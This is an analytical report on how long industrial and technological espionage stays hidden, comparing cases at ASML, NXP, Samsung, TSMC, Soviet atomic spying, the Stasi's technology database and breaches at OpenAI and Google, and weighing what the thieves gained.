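ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon and sells software for designing masks, the stencils that carry those patterns. In 2015 employees of its software subsidiary in Silicon Valley took large files away on memory sticks, according to BusinessLIVE's *ASML suffered intellectual property theft but denounces national conspiracy* (2019). The files went to XTAL, a competitor that former ASML staff had founded in 2014. One engineer was accused of stealing all two million lines of source code for an important ASML program, according to trial transcripts cited by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He allegedly shared part of it with employees of XTAL and of Dongfang, a Chinese company.

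ASML says that it discovered the theft itself and immediately sued in open court in 2016, so the dwell time was probably about a year. A jury found against XTAL on 28 November 2018, and several publications reported the verdict. The theft became widely known after the newspaper Financieele Dagblad published an article about it on 11 April 2019. DutchNews' *Chinese spies steal secrets from Dutch chip maker ASML* (2019) describes that article as based on the newspaper's own research and the Californian court documents.

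The theft stayed hidden for about one, three or four years, depending on whether we count to the lawsuit, the verdict or the newspaper article. The complaint was public in 2016, but finding it required knowing to look for a lawsuit against an obscure software company. Someone who followed chip industry news could have heard of the theft in November 2018, so that is probably the best date for most purposes. April 2019 is better for judging China's progress, because the newspaper presented the theft as Chinese espionage, while the earlier story was about a Californian competitor.

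This choice can distort a whole collection of cases. A researcher using newspapers will record 2019 for ASML, and one using court files will record 2016. If a collection takes its foreign cases from newspapers and its American ones from court files, American companies will seem to disclose thefts much sooner, even if they don't.

ASML rejected the newspaper's account on the day it appeared, saying that "a handful of our own employees" had robbed the company to enrich themselves and denying that it was the victim of a national conspiracy (ASML, 2019). At the trial, however, ASML's lead lawyer had called the theft "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government," according to the transcripts. Each statement served the company's interests at the time, since a lawyer wants a jury to take the theft seriously, while a company with customers in China has reason to avoid accusing the Chinese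 government. The jury's verdict concerned XTAL's conduct and did not settle whether the theft was a plot for the Chinese government.

The XTAL case is better evidence than the Nortel case that a theft helped the thief. In May 2019 the court awarded ASML $845 million, mainly, according to ASML, for the research and development costs that XTAL had saved. XTAL was bankrupt, so ASML could not collect the money, though it expected to get most of XTAL's intellectual property. The court also barred XTAL from working on software that ASML alleged was contaminated with ASML's secrets, but the order could do little about any code that had already reached Beijing.

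### NXP

NXP, another Dutch chip company, had hackers in its network from late 2017 to early 2020. Researchers link the group, known as Chimera, to China. The hackers started with passwords from earlier data leaks, guessed others by trying many combinations, and changed phone numbers on accounts to get around two-step login checks. They took chip designs and the contents of mailboxes. They moved the data out through ordinary cloud services from companies such as Microsoft and Dropbox, according to CCStartup, so the traffic would have been hard to distinguish from normal office work.

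NXP did not notice any of this. In September 2019 the same hackers broke into the reservation systems of Transavia, a Dutch airline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. Transavia discovered its breach that autumn. The Dutch magazine Computable reports that investigators from the security firm Fox-IT then found connections between the airline's systems and internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. NXP learned of its intruders in early 2020, just over two years after they got in.

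An airline's security problem therefore exposed a theft of chip designs. If the hackers had kept the two operations separate, NXP might have gone on losing data for years. Large hacking groups commonly reuse tools and connections to save effort, so the least secretive operation a group runs can expose its others. A group that stole from only one company, using equipment it never used elsewhere, would avoid this risk.

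The newspaper NRC made the theft public in November 2023, on the 24th according to the Dutch security consultancy Dyami (2023). The disclosure lag was nearly four years and the concealment time about six.

Some of the information had been available earlier. NXP had mentioned the breach in several annual reports, saying that it did not expect a material effect on its business, as van Gerven notes in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*. Fox-IT had also published a report on Chimera's methods, which it later deleted, describing an unnamed European chipmaker that the group had entered in early "Q4 2017". An alert reader might have connected these reports, though a vague sentence in an annual report is weak evidence that a competitor has a company's designs. The details became public only when NRC identified the victim.

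NXP confirmed to the press that the hackers had taken intellectual property. According to SC Magazine, it had not told the public because it saw little risk that anyone could use the data to replicate its designs. NXP may have been right, since the hackers could have missed much of what a complete chip design includes, but it also had the most to lose from saying otherwise. No rival's product has been publicly traced to the stolen files, so outsiders have little evidence to test the company's judgement.

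NXP's silence illustrates the problem with materiality tests. A thief that operates in another market, or uses the designs to train its own engineers, can gain a lot without costing the victim much revenue.

### Samsung and CXMT

Samsung lost the recipe for its "10-nanometre-class" DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. It had become the first company to mass-produce this type of chip in February 2016, after five years of research and an investment of 1.6 trillion won, or about $1.2 billion (Shaik, 2025, *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China*). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company, then recruited some of the engineers who had done the work.

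The theft from Samsung reportedly began in 2016. Prosecutors say that a Samsung researcher leaving for CXMT copied out 600 steps of the manufacturing process by hand, according to *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025). Handwriting avoided Samsung's digital security. A former department head named Kim also obtained Samsung's technical data for CXMT with the help of insiders, according to the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes.

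Prosecutors indicted Kim in January 2024 and a researcher named Jeon in May 2025. On 23 December 2025 they announced charges against ten more people, including a former Samsung executive, and held five of them in custody. The concealment time was about eight years measured to Kim's indictment, or nearly ten measured to December 2025, when prosecutors described the full scale of the leak. The January 2024 date is better because forecasters knew from then on that CXMT had Samsung's secrets.

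Outsiders cannot reliably tell how much of the eight years was dwell time and how much was disclosure lag. Samsung or the authorities must have known of the theft before January 2024, but they may have known for months or years while investigating in secret.

Prosecutors make strong claims about what CXMT gained:

- It used Samsung's technology to reach mass production of 10-nanometre-class DRAM, according to their announcement as reported by OODA Loop.
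- The leak helped to prepare the way for China's development of high-bandwidth memory, as Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025) relates. This memory consists of stacked DRAM chips and is a critical component of AI computers, so a company needs a good DRAM process before it can make it.
- Samsung lost an estimated 5 trillion won of revenue in 2025 alone, about three times what it had spent on the technology. domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage* also reports an estimate of tens of trillions of won in damage to the South Korean economy.

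Prosecutors made these claims when they announced the charges, before any of the ten defendants had answered them in court. The initial leak is better established, because a court had already sentenced Kim to seven years in prison, but the size of CXMT's gain is much less certain.

It is hard to tell how much the stolen documents helped CXMT, because it also hired Samsung's people. An engineer who has spent years on DRAM knows which approaches fail, and can legally use that general experience at a new employer. A defendant could argue that the same staff would have reached mass production without the documents, only later. Prosecutors have an interest in attributing the whole gain to the documents. The documents probably account for part of it, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many years the 600 steps saved.

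Samsung's five years of research don't provide that estimate either. CXMT might have needed longer than Samsung because it was a newcomer, or less time because it knew from Samsung's products that the technology worked and could buy equipment from suppliers who had learned from earlier customers. Still, if the prosecutors are right about high-bandwidth memory, stolen know-how from 2016 was helping CXMT nine years later.

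### TSMC

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the most advanced chips for customers such as Nvidia and Apple. In 2025 it discovered that Chen Li-ming, a former engineer, had been collecting data on its newest manufacturing process, known as 2-nanometre. Chen had left for the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment. From August 2023 he asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops and photographed the screens with his phone, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 (2026), in *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑*.

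Chen wanted Tokyo Electron to improve its etching machines and win orders for TSMC's 2-nanometre production lines. Because Tokyo Electron was a TSMC supplier, the theft probably did little to reduce TSMC's lead over other chipmakers. It might have done more if Tokyo Electron had used the data in machines it sold to TSMC's competitors.

TSMC detected the leak through its monitoring in the summer of 2025 and reported it to the authorities. On 5 August they announced that they had detained three people, and on 27 August prosecutors indicted three, as Lee (2025) reported in *Taiwan prosecutors indict three people for stealing TSMC trade secrets*. The disclosure lag was a few weeks.

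The theft took much longer to detect than to disclose. Chen had been collecting photographs of TSMC's files for nearly two years when the company noticed. His contacts were allowed to open the files, and photographing a laptop screen with a phone leaves no record on the laptop. TSMC's logs would have shown engineers reading documents, which is a normal part of their work, so someone had to notice that the pattern of reading was odd.

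#### The engineer whom the first investigation missed

Chen Wei-chieh, a TSMC engineer who was not named in the first indictment, also sent photographs of secret files to Chen Li-ming from May 2024 to June 2025. He had no permission to use the database, so he logged in with the passwords of colleagues who did not know what he was doing. The logs would therefore have shown the colleagues' names.

He was discovered partly because of a computer fault. Lu, a Tokyo Electron employee, had deleted pictures of TSMC secrets that Chen Li-ming had taken. When the files later reappeared for unknown reasons, she told her employer, which told the investigators (謝, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, 2026). Prosecutors found TSMC material on a Tokyo Electron hard drive. On 5 January 2026 they charged Chen Li-ming, Chen Wei-chieh, Lu and Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit in connection with secrets from TSMC's 14-nanometre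 technology (Focus Taiwan, *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft*, 2026).

Chen Wei-chieh might have escaped if the files had not reappeared. He had already taken the precaution of replacing his phone and work computer when he learned that Chen Li-ming was under investigation, according to a detention order from Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026). The same order lists TSMC's account and monitoring records among the evidence against him. The records helped prove what he had done once investigators knew where to look, but for a year they had not stopped him.

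#### The sentences

On 27 April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh to six. Two other former TSMC engineers received three years and two years. The court fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit 150 million Taiwan dollars, about $5 million, but suspended the penalty for three years on condition that the unit pay TSMC 100 million and the treasury 50 million. The unit said in May that it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*).

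Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July 2026, making their sentences final. The lower court had given Lu a suspended ten-month sentence for destroying evidence, and Lu still had an appeal pending. The final judgment against the main defendants came less than a year after the first public announcement of the case, whereas ASML waited more than two years just for a jury verdict.

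#### Another TSMC case took longer to surface

In July 2026 prosecutors charged a former deputy manager at TSMC with copying 21 documents on core technologies. They allege that in 2023 and 2024 he worked with a man from Hong Kong to set up a chip-materials analysis company in China, according to *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026). The concealment time was probably two to three years.

Accounts differ on how the case came to light. That article credits TSMC's internal investigation with finding the copying. 林 (2026), in *涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 前台積電副理移審法院*, traces the discovery to evidence that the authorities had seized while separately investigating whether the Hong Kong man was building a Chinese spy network in Taiwan. Both accounts can be true if prosecutors alerted TSMC and the company then searched its records. In that case, TSMC's monitoring was useful mainly after someone else had supplied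 a name, as with Chen Wei-chieh.

The three groups of leakers worked at TSMC during the same period, and their cases became public in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The first case alone would have made TSMC's monitoring look better than it was.

### Why some cases came out sooner

| Case | Theft began | Victim noticed | Public learned | Dwell time | Disclosure lag | Concealment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
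| ASML | 2015 | by 2016 | 2016, November 2018 or April 2019 | about 1 year | about 0, 2 or 3 years | about 1, 3 or 4 years |
| NXP | late 2017 | early 2020 | November 2023 | just over 2 years | nearly 4 years | about 6 years |
| Samsung | 2016 | by January 2024 | January 2024 | unknown | unknown | about 8 years |
| TSMC, Chen Li-ming | August 2023 | summer 2025 | 5 August 2025 | nearly 2 years | weeks | 2 years |
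| TSMC, Chen Wei-chieh | May 2024 | by January 2026 | 5 January 2026 | up to 20 months | a few months at most | 20 months |
| TSMC, deputy manager | 2023 or 2024 | unknown | July 2026 | unknown | unknown | about 2 to 3 years |

Better monitoring explains only part of the difference. ASML and TSMC both found thefts themselves, but took a year or more to do so. Monitoring works best against people who move files. ASML says it has made theft by memory stick much harder, but this would not have stopped the Samsung researcher who used handwritten notes or Chen Li-ming, who used his phone. A company that blocks the easy methods will catch careless thieves sooner, but it will also lead careful ones to use methods that leave no record.

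The disclosure lag depends much more on what the victim does next, which depends in part on whether the thief is an insider. An employee can be identified and usually lives where the police can arrest him. A company that reports him may recover its documents, deter his colleagues and win damages. NXP's hackers were presumably in China, beyond the reach of Dutch police, so publicity would have caused the company some embarrassment and gained it very little. This is a reason to expect companies to keep detected thefts by foreign hackers quiet more often than detected thefts by staff.

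A lawsuit or prosecution puts a theft on the public record, but criminal cases attract attention faster than civil ones. TSMC's case made the news as soon as the authorities announced the detentions. Taiwan had changed its National Security Act in 2022 to punish the theft of core technologies, and this was the first such case, so prosecutors had a strong reason to publicise it. Criminal charges also made the theft of Google's chip designs public. ASML's civil suit was also on the public record, but it went largely unnoticed for two years.

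None of these companies settled quietly with the thief, but a company that did so would be missing from the table. An employer can require a departing engineer to return the files and sign a promise of silence, and a competitor may pay to avoid a trial. Thefts settled this way have a short dwell time and a disclosure lag that may never end. Nobody knows how common such settlements are, but they are a good reason to distinguish detected thefts from public ones.

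### Discovery through a rival's product

A rival's product can also reveal a theft, by resembling the victim's too closely or by reaching the market too soon. Memory chips are fairly easy to examine, because anyone can buy one, cut it open and look at its structure under a microscope. A victim that finds its own unusual design choices or mistakes in a competitor's chip has good reason to investigate.

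This kind of discovery is slow because the theft stays hidden at least until the thief has built a product, which takes years in chipmaking. It also misses thieves who never sell anything recognisable. NXP's hackers may have used its designs for study, and Tokyo Electron would have used TSMC's data to improve its etching machines, where little of it would have been visible.

Products are often ambiguous evidence of theft too. CXMT sold DRAM for several years before the first indictment, so its rapid progress was public. But hiring experienced engineers and spending heavily could also explain that progress, and a finished chip does not reveal every step that produced it. An outsider could reasonably have become more suspicious of CXMT without being able to say what it had taken or when.

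AI developers can turn a stolen method into a product much faster than chipmakers can, perhaps within months, so a suspicious product could appear sooner. It would probably be harder to tell whether the product came from theft, because most training methods leave no clear mark on a model's answers and competitors often reach similar methods independently. A model that is surprisingly good for its developer's known budget is some evidence of theft, but an unusually talented research team could also produce one.

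## Soviet and East German spying, seen through opened archives

Breach statistics and court cases miss thefts that nobody detected, but spy agencies' files can reveal some of them. The most useful examples come from Soviet spying on the atomic bomb and East Germany's theft of Western industrial technology.

### Three atomic spies

In February 1943 the US Army began a secret programme, later code-named Venona, to examine encrypted Soviet diplomatic messages (Benson, *The Venona Story*). The messages contained reports about spies, and in about 1948 the FBI began to match code names to real people. Several of these people had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bomb.

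Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled from Germany to Britain, started work on the British atomic project in 1941 and moved to the Manhattan Project in 1943, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), on the British government's history blog. The University of Edinburgh's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his spying from 1943. A document from the Soviet archives, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, lists him as a source from August 1941, two years earlier. Investigators identified him through Venona in 1949. He confessed in January 1950, and on 1 March a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

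The public learned about Fuchs within months of his detection largely because he confessed. According to the National Archives in London, the investigation itself produced no evidence of his espionage, and his conviction rested solely on the confession. If he had kept quiet, the British government could not have convicted him without revealing that the Americans were reading Soviet messages.

Theodore Hall arrived at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, in January 1944 and was passing secrets to the Soviet Union by the end of that year. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, began to pursue him in April 1950, according to Bunk's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. The FBI never arrested him. The government had decided that keeping the Venona decrypts secret mattered more than convicting individual spies, according to the Washington Examiner's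 *Outed from the Cold*, so scores of people identified in them never faced trial.

The government released the first decrypts in July 1995 and eventually published about 2,900 messages, according to the CIA's *Venona* (1996). The release led to the first public identification of Hall, The Independent reported. By then the FBI had suspected him for 45 years. Officials still withheld some names in the messages to protect people's privacy.

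George Koval's spying took even longer to become public. Koval, born in Iowa and trained by Soviet military intelligence, joined the Manhattan Project as an American soldier. In Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, a former colleague recalls FBI agents asking about him nearly a decade after the war, when Koval was already back in the Soviet Union. A Russian historian described his spying in 2002, but only under his code name, Delmar. On 2 November 2007 Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award and published his real name, and ten days later the New York Times article *A Spy's Path* (2007) made him widely known. According to Air Mail's *Sleeper Agent*, the FBI had tried for more than half a century to keep his spying secret.

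| Spy | Spying began | Authorities identified or suspected him | Public learned | Dwell time | Disclosure lag | Concealment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | August 1941 | 1949 | early 1950 | about 8 years | months | about 8½ years |
| Hall | late 1944 | by April 1950 | 1995 | about 5 years | about 45 years | about 51 years |
| Koval | about 1944 | by the mid-1950s | November 2007 | about 10 years | over 50 years | about 63 years |

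The dwell times are fairly similar, and the disclosure lags account for nearly all the difference. Such famous cases are weak evidence of how long ordinary espionage stays hidden, but they show that a government can know about a theft for decades without telling its citizens, and for reasons other than embarrassment. An intelligence agency that learned of a theft from an AI company by intercepting the thief's messages might not tell even the company, to protect its access to those messages.

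### How much time the spies saved the Soviet Union

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviets are rough. The University of Edinburgh credits Fuchs with saving them at least one year's work. *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on the blog of MiGFlug, a company that sells jet flights, says historians estimate that atomic espionage as a whole saved one to two years. Neither source gives a calculation, and a precise one is impossible because nobody can observe how long the Soviet project would have taken without spies.

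Spying could plausibly have saved that much. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, read a stolen British report in late 1942 and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov then followed the route that the Manhattan Project had already shown to work. He also knew from Los Alamos that plutonium needed a special method of detonation, implosion, so his team did not have to learn this by trying a simpler method and failing.

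But other things probably limited the pace. The historian David Holloway, in an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), argues that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without spying, only more slowly. In 1941, two of them calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, starting from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, had published openly.

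Uranium was a much bigger worry, because in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. In 1945 a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reportedly thought this had saved a year in building the first reactor. That find may therefore have saved as much time as everything Fuchs supplied, by the lower estimate of his contribution.

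These savings can't simply be added together. Suppose a country needs three years to design a bomb and four to produce the plutonium, and can do both at once. A stolen design that cuts the first task to one year would not bring the bomb forward, but a stolen method for building reactors might. The Soviet reactor that made the plutonium started in June 1948, and the first test followed on 29 August 1949. This suggests that plutonium was one of the last things ready, so information about how to produce it probably saved more time than the details of the bomb.

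The thief also has to believe what it has stolen and use it. The British report reached Moscow in October 1941, but nothing happened for almost a year, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap and the German army was advancing on the city. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only after the Americans had shown at Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

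Secrecy slowed the work further. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he steered them by suggesting promising ideas in meetings, according to a summary of Holloway's book by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Peierls, who had brought Fuchs into the British project, wrote in a 1995 review of the book in The New York Review of Books that the Soviet designers also rechecked Fuchs's description because they could not be sure it was reliable.

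Peierls's review also describes the Soviet hydrogen bomb project, in which scientists had no effective help from spies because the early American ideas that Fuchs had passed on turned out to be misleading. They nevertheless tested a first version in August 1953 and a much more powerful one in November 1955. This suggests that they could eventually have built the atomic bomb without spies. It doesn't prove that the atomic spies were unimportant, because the hydrogen bomb project already had the reactors, factories and staff from the atomic bomb project.

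US intelligence failed to predict the 1949 Soviet test, as War on the Rocks notes. The CIA's "most probable date" for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, according to MiGFlug, which was nearly four years too late. If espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, it accounts for at most about half of that error. Part of the rest may have come from misjudging the uranium supply. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium.

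### The Stasi's database

East Germany's archives provide much broader evidence. Its Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West supplied. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses it to estimate how much the stolen information helped East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

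The database holds 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with its date of arrival, keywords and the informant's code name. The Stasi carried out some of the thefts on request. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, with delivery planned for 1987. Several informants supplied relevant material in the summer of 1988.

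Many informants worked for a long time without being stopped. Glitz and Meyersson list the 20 informants who delivered the most items. Fifteen of them were active over a span of ten years or more, and the median span was between 14 and 15 years. One, code-named Alfred, supplied 890 items between 1970 and 1989. He was apparently Peter Alwardt, an engineer at the West German electronics company AEG-Telefunken.

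These figures are biased toward long careers, because an informant who lasts longer delivers more and is more likely to make the list. The database also ends in 1989, which cuts some careers short. Even so, these careers lasted far longer than the 122-day median for Mandiant's espionage cases. Glitz and Meyersson think West German authorities exposed few of the industrial informants while those informants were active. If the East German state had survived, most of these thefts would probably still be hidden.

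### What the stolen information was worth

Glitz and Meyersson studied whether East Germany caught up with West Germany faster in the industries it spied on most. They measured this by total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. By this measure, West German industry was nearly three times as productive as East German industry in 1989.

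They first matched the stolen items to industries. They assigned 55% of the 2,000 most common keywords, such as "microelectronics" and "chemistry", to at least one of 16 industries. An item counted towards an industry if it carried any of that industry's keywords. This placed 151,627 items, two-thirds of which concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

They then compared the items that arrived over three years, relative to the industry's output, with the change in the productivity gap over the next three. Their preferred equation is, in simplified form:

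change in log gap = −0.049 × items per million euros of output − 0.024 × difference in patenting − 0.589 × initial log gap + industry and year effects

Patent applications are a proxy for each country's own research. The industry and year effects control for lasting differences between industries and for events that affected all of them at once. The gap narrowed by about 7 percentage points more (0.049 × 1.4) in an industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output, which is one standard deviation.

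Glitz and Meyersson estimated the total effect by simulating East German productivity with no stolen information. In the simulation, the average ratio of West German to East German productivity in 1989 rises by 6.3%, from 2.89 to about 3.07. By this estimate, spying made East German productivity 6.3% higher. The 2017 draft misleadingly says that the average gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without spying, when it would have grown by about 18 points, from 189% to 207%.

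The estimate also rose in later versions. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives 9.5%, from another draft. In the final article, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower without espionage. Espionage therefore made East German productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

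The published figure should replace the 6.3%, but the change is a reason for caution. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap* (2022) reports that the effect of one standard deviation of stolen information rose only slightly, from 6.9 points in the draft to 7.3 in the final version. The total still more than doubled, so it probably depends heavily on how the simulation is set up. In the 2017 data, East German productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the average industry. At that rate, a gain of 6% to 15% is worth roughly four to nine years of growth, from about twenty years of spying.

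#### A few items did most of the work

From 1980 the Stasi graded items by quality, and evaluators gave only 2.8% of the graded items the top grade. In the 2017 draft, a top-graded item had about 70 times the estimated effect of an average item, while items graded "valuable" or "average", which made up most of the material, had no detectable effect.

Items that the Stasi considered of low value also appeared to help, and by more than those it considered valuable, which makes little sense. Most items had no grade, and Glitz and Meyersson filled many of the gaps with the informant's average grade. But the main result fits the atomic case, where a few documents mattered far more than the rest. Even a complete count of thefts would therefore be a poor measure of how much the thieves gained.

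#### Checks and limits

The basic result held up in most of the draft's checks. Leaving out computers and electronics changed the coefficient only from −0.049 to −0.043. Accounting for imports made little difference, as did using machine learning to assign items to industries.

The Stasi may have targeted industries that were about to catch up or fall behind anyway, which would distort the estimated effect of spying. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson used material from informants who were already in place in 1970, before the Stasi could have known how each industry would develop. They also used cases in which productive informants stopped reporting, often perhaps because they retired or changed jobs. The two methods gave effects of −0.066 and −0.121, both larger than the main estimate.

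They also tested whether the information the Stasi collected "explained" changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, none of which had received it. It did not, apart from a weak result for Luxembourg, and testing 18 countries will often produce one such result by chance.

The evidence is thin in places. The study covers only 16 industries, and with one-year instead of three-year periods, the effect on productivity was no longer significant under the stricter of two tests. Economists also had to reconstruct East German output from the records of a planned economy whose prices meant little. The study supports the claim that spying helped, but it does not support a precise figure for how much.

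### When stolen knowledge helps most

East Germany gained most in industries where it was already close to the West. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap. The effect of each item was about twelve times as large in the closest group as in the most distant one, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) describes the idea that a firm can exploit its competitors' knowledge only by doing its own research.

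In computers and electronics, West Germany's lead over East Germany grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989, despite some 100,000 stolen items. The draft's simulation puts the 1989 lead at 562% without espionage. That probably overstates how much the spying helped, because the simulation gives each item the same effect in every industry, while the industries that gained most were those closer to the West, and electronics was one of the furthest behind. Leading Chinese AI developers are only months behind the Americans, so they look more like the industries that gained most.

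A thief may also lack the equipment to use what it has stolen. The Soviet Union had a description of the bomb four years before it had a bomb, and spent much of that time obtaining uranium and building reactors. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to uranium and reactors is computing power. Western export controls denied East Germany many advanced machines, so Glitz and Meyersson checked whether spying was more or less valuable in industries that could import little. They found no clear difference. They suggest that stolen knowledge partly replaces imports but also works better alongside them, and that the two effects may have cancelled out.

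Spying can also weaken a country's own research. East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. In the draft's simulation, this lost research cancelled about a quarter of the benefit from spying. Patents are an imperfect measure, because an engineer copying a Western chip has little to patent, but the Stasi's estimate that its spying saved 75 million marks of research spending also suggests that theft replaced some research. A country that relies on theft in this way may find it harder to keep up once the stolen information stops arriving, as it stopped for East German companies after 1989.

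A lead can also shrink if the victim slows down. Glitz and Meyersson found no effect on West German productivity, as one would expect when the two economies barely competed. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied American companies, which do compete with the thief's products. They compiled 164 publicly disclosed incidents, and China was the beneficiary in 80% of them.

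The revenue and research spending of companies that lost secrets fell by roughly 40% within five years. Companies that spies targeted unsuccessfully saw no such fall, which makes it less likely that spies chose companies that were about to decline. One of the unsuccessful targets was the paint maker Valspar, whose technical director was arrested before he could deliver the secrets he had downloaded.

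The thieves' gains are less clear. Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that Chinese exporters won a larger share of world markets in the affected industries, although Chinese companies could have used the secrets to sell more at home. The victims' losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where an established technology can stay valuable for years. AI companies spend heavily on research and their methods date quickly, so a stolen method probably does less lasting damage to the company that invented it. The sample contains only thefts that became public, often through prosecutions, so it may overrepresent the ones that hurt the victim most.

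## Two breaches at AI companies: OpenAI and Google

A hacker took technical details from OpenAI in early 2023, and an engineer named Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages from Google in 2022 and 2023. Both cases became public in 2024, 15 to 22 months after the thefts began. OpenAI discovered its breach within about four months but kept it from the public for more than a year. Google noticed Ding's copying 19 months after it began, and the case became public about ten weeks later.

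### OpenAI

The hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. This account comes from two anonymous people familiar with the incident, who spoke to the New York Times. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

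OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Their reasons were that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and that they saw no threat to national security, because they thought the hacker was a private person with no known links to a foreign state.

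Neither reason is good evidence of what a competitor could have learned. A training method can leak without any customer data being stolen. The belief about the hacker is more relevant, but OpenAI has not published its evidence for it, and a private hacker can also sell what he finds. The FBI might have been able to check that belief, because it sees intrusions at many companies. NXP learned of its intruders only because investigators connected them with a break-in at an airline, and OpenAI gave up the chance of a similar connection by telling nobody outside the company.

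The hacker reached no code, which is reassuring about model weights but much less so about algorithmic insights. These can leak through a single conversation, and the hacker got into a forum where employees discussed their latest work. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its design secret, so details of that design would have interested competitors. Nobody has published which discussions the hacker read, or shown that anyone used the information.

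The executives' view of the risk was common at the time. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. She was talking about misuse, such as help with weapons. A theft that does no such harm can still save a competitor months of research.

Some employees disagreed with the executives. They worried that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology by the same means, and they questioned how seriously OpenAI took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing from it. He later forecast publicly that American laboratories would leak their secrets to China.

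OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the dismissal was political. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report by the website The Information that the alleged leak was to journalists. Aschenbrenner then alluded to the breach on a podcast, and the Times published the details on 4 July 2024.

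OpenAI has not said exactly when the hacker got in or when it noticed the break-in, so the intervals are approximate. The dwell time was at most about four months, because the break-in happened in early 2023 and staff knew by April. The disclosure lag was at least 14 months, and the concealment time was between about 15 and 18 months.

A breach can stay out of the news for a long time even when many people know about it. OpenAI's executives told the whole staff about theirs, and the story still took more than a year to reach a newspaper, although OpenAI was one of the most closely reported companies in the world and its employees were openly arguing about security. A company that told only its security team, and whose staff were on better terms with its managers, could probably have kept the same breach quiet for much longer. The law would not have forced OpenAI to disclose it, because the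 company was private and the securities rule that led to F5's filing did not apply.

### Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. He uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). His job entitled him to see much of this material, so opening it would not have looked suspicious.

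The files described Google's Tensor Processing Units, the chips it designs for training and running AI models, and its systems built around another company's graphics chips (GPUs). They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They contained no model weights and, as far as the charges show, no methods for training a better model. They are closer to algorithmic insights than to weights, because a thief could apply them to successive generations of machines. The chip designs would be useful only to somebody who could have chips manufactured, but any company that had bought enough chips could use the knowledge of how to coordinate them.

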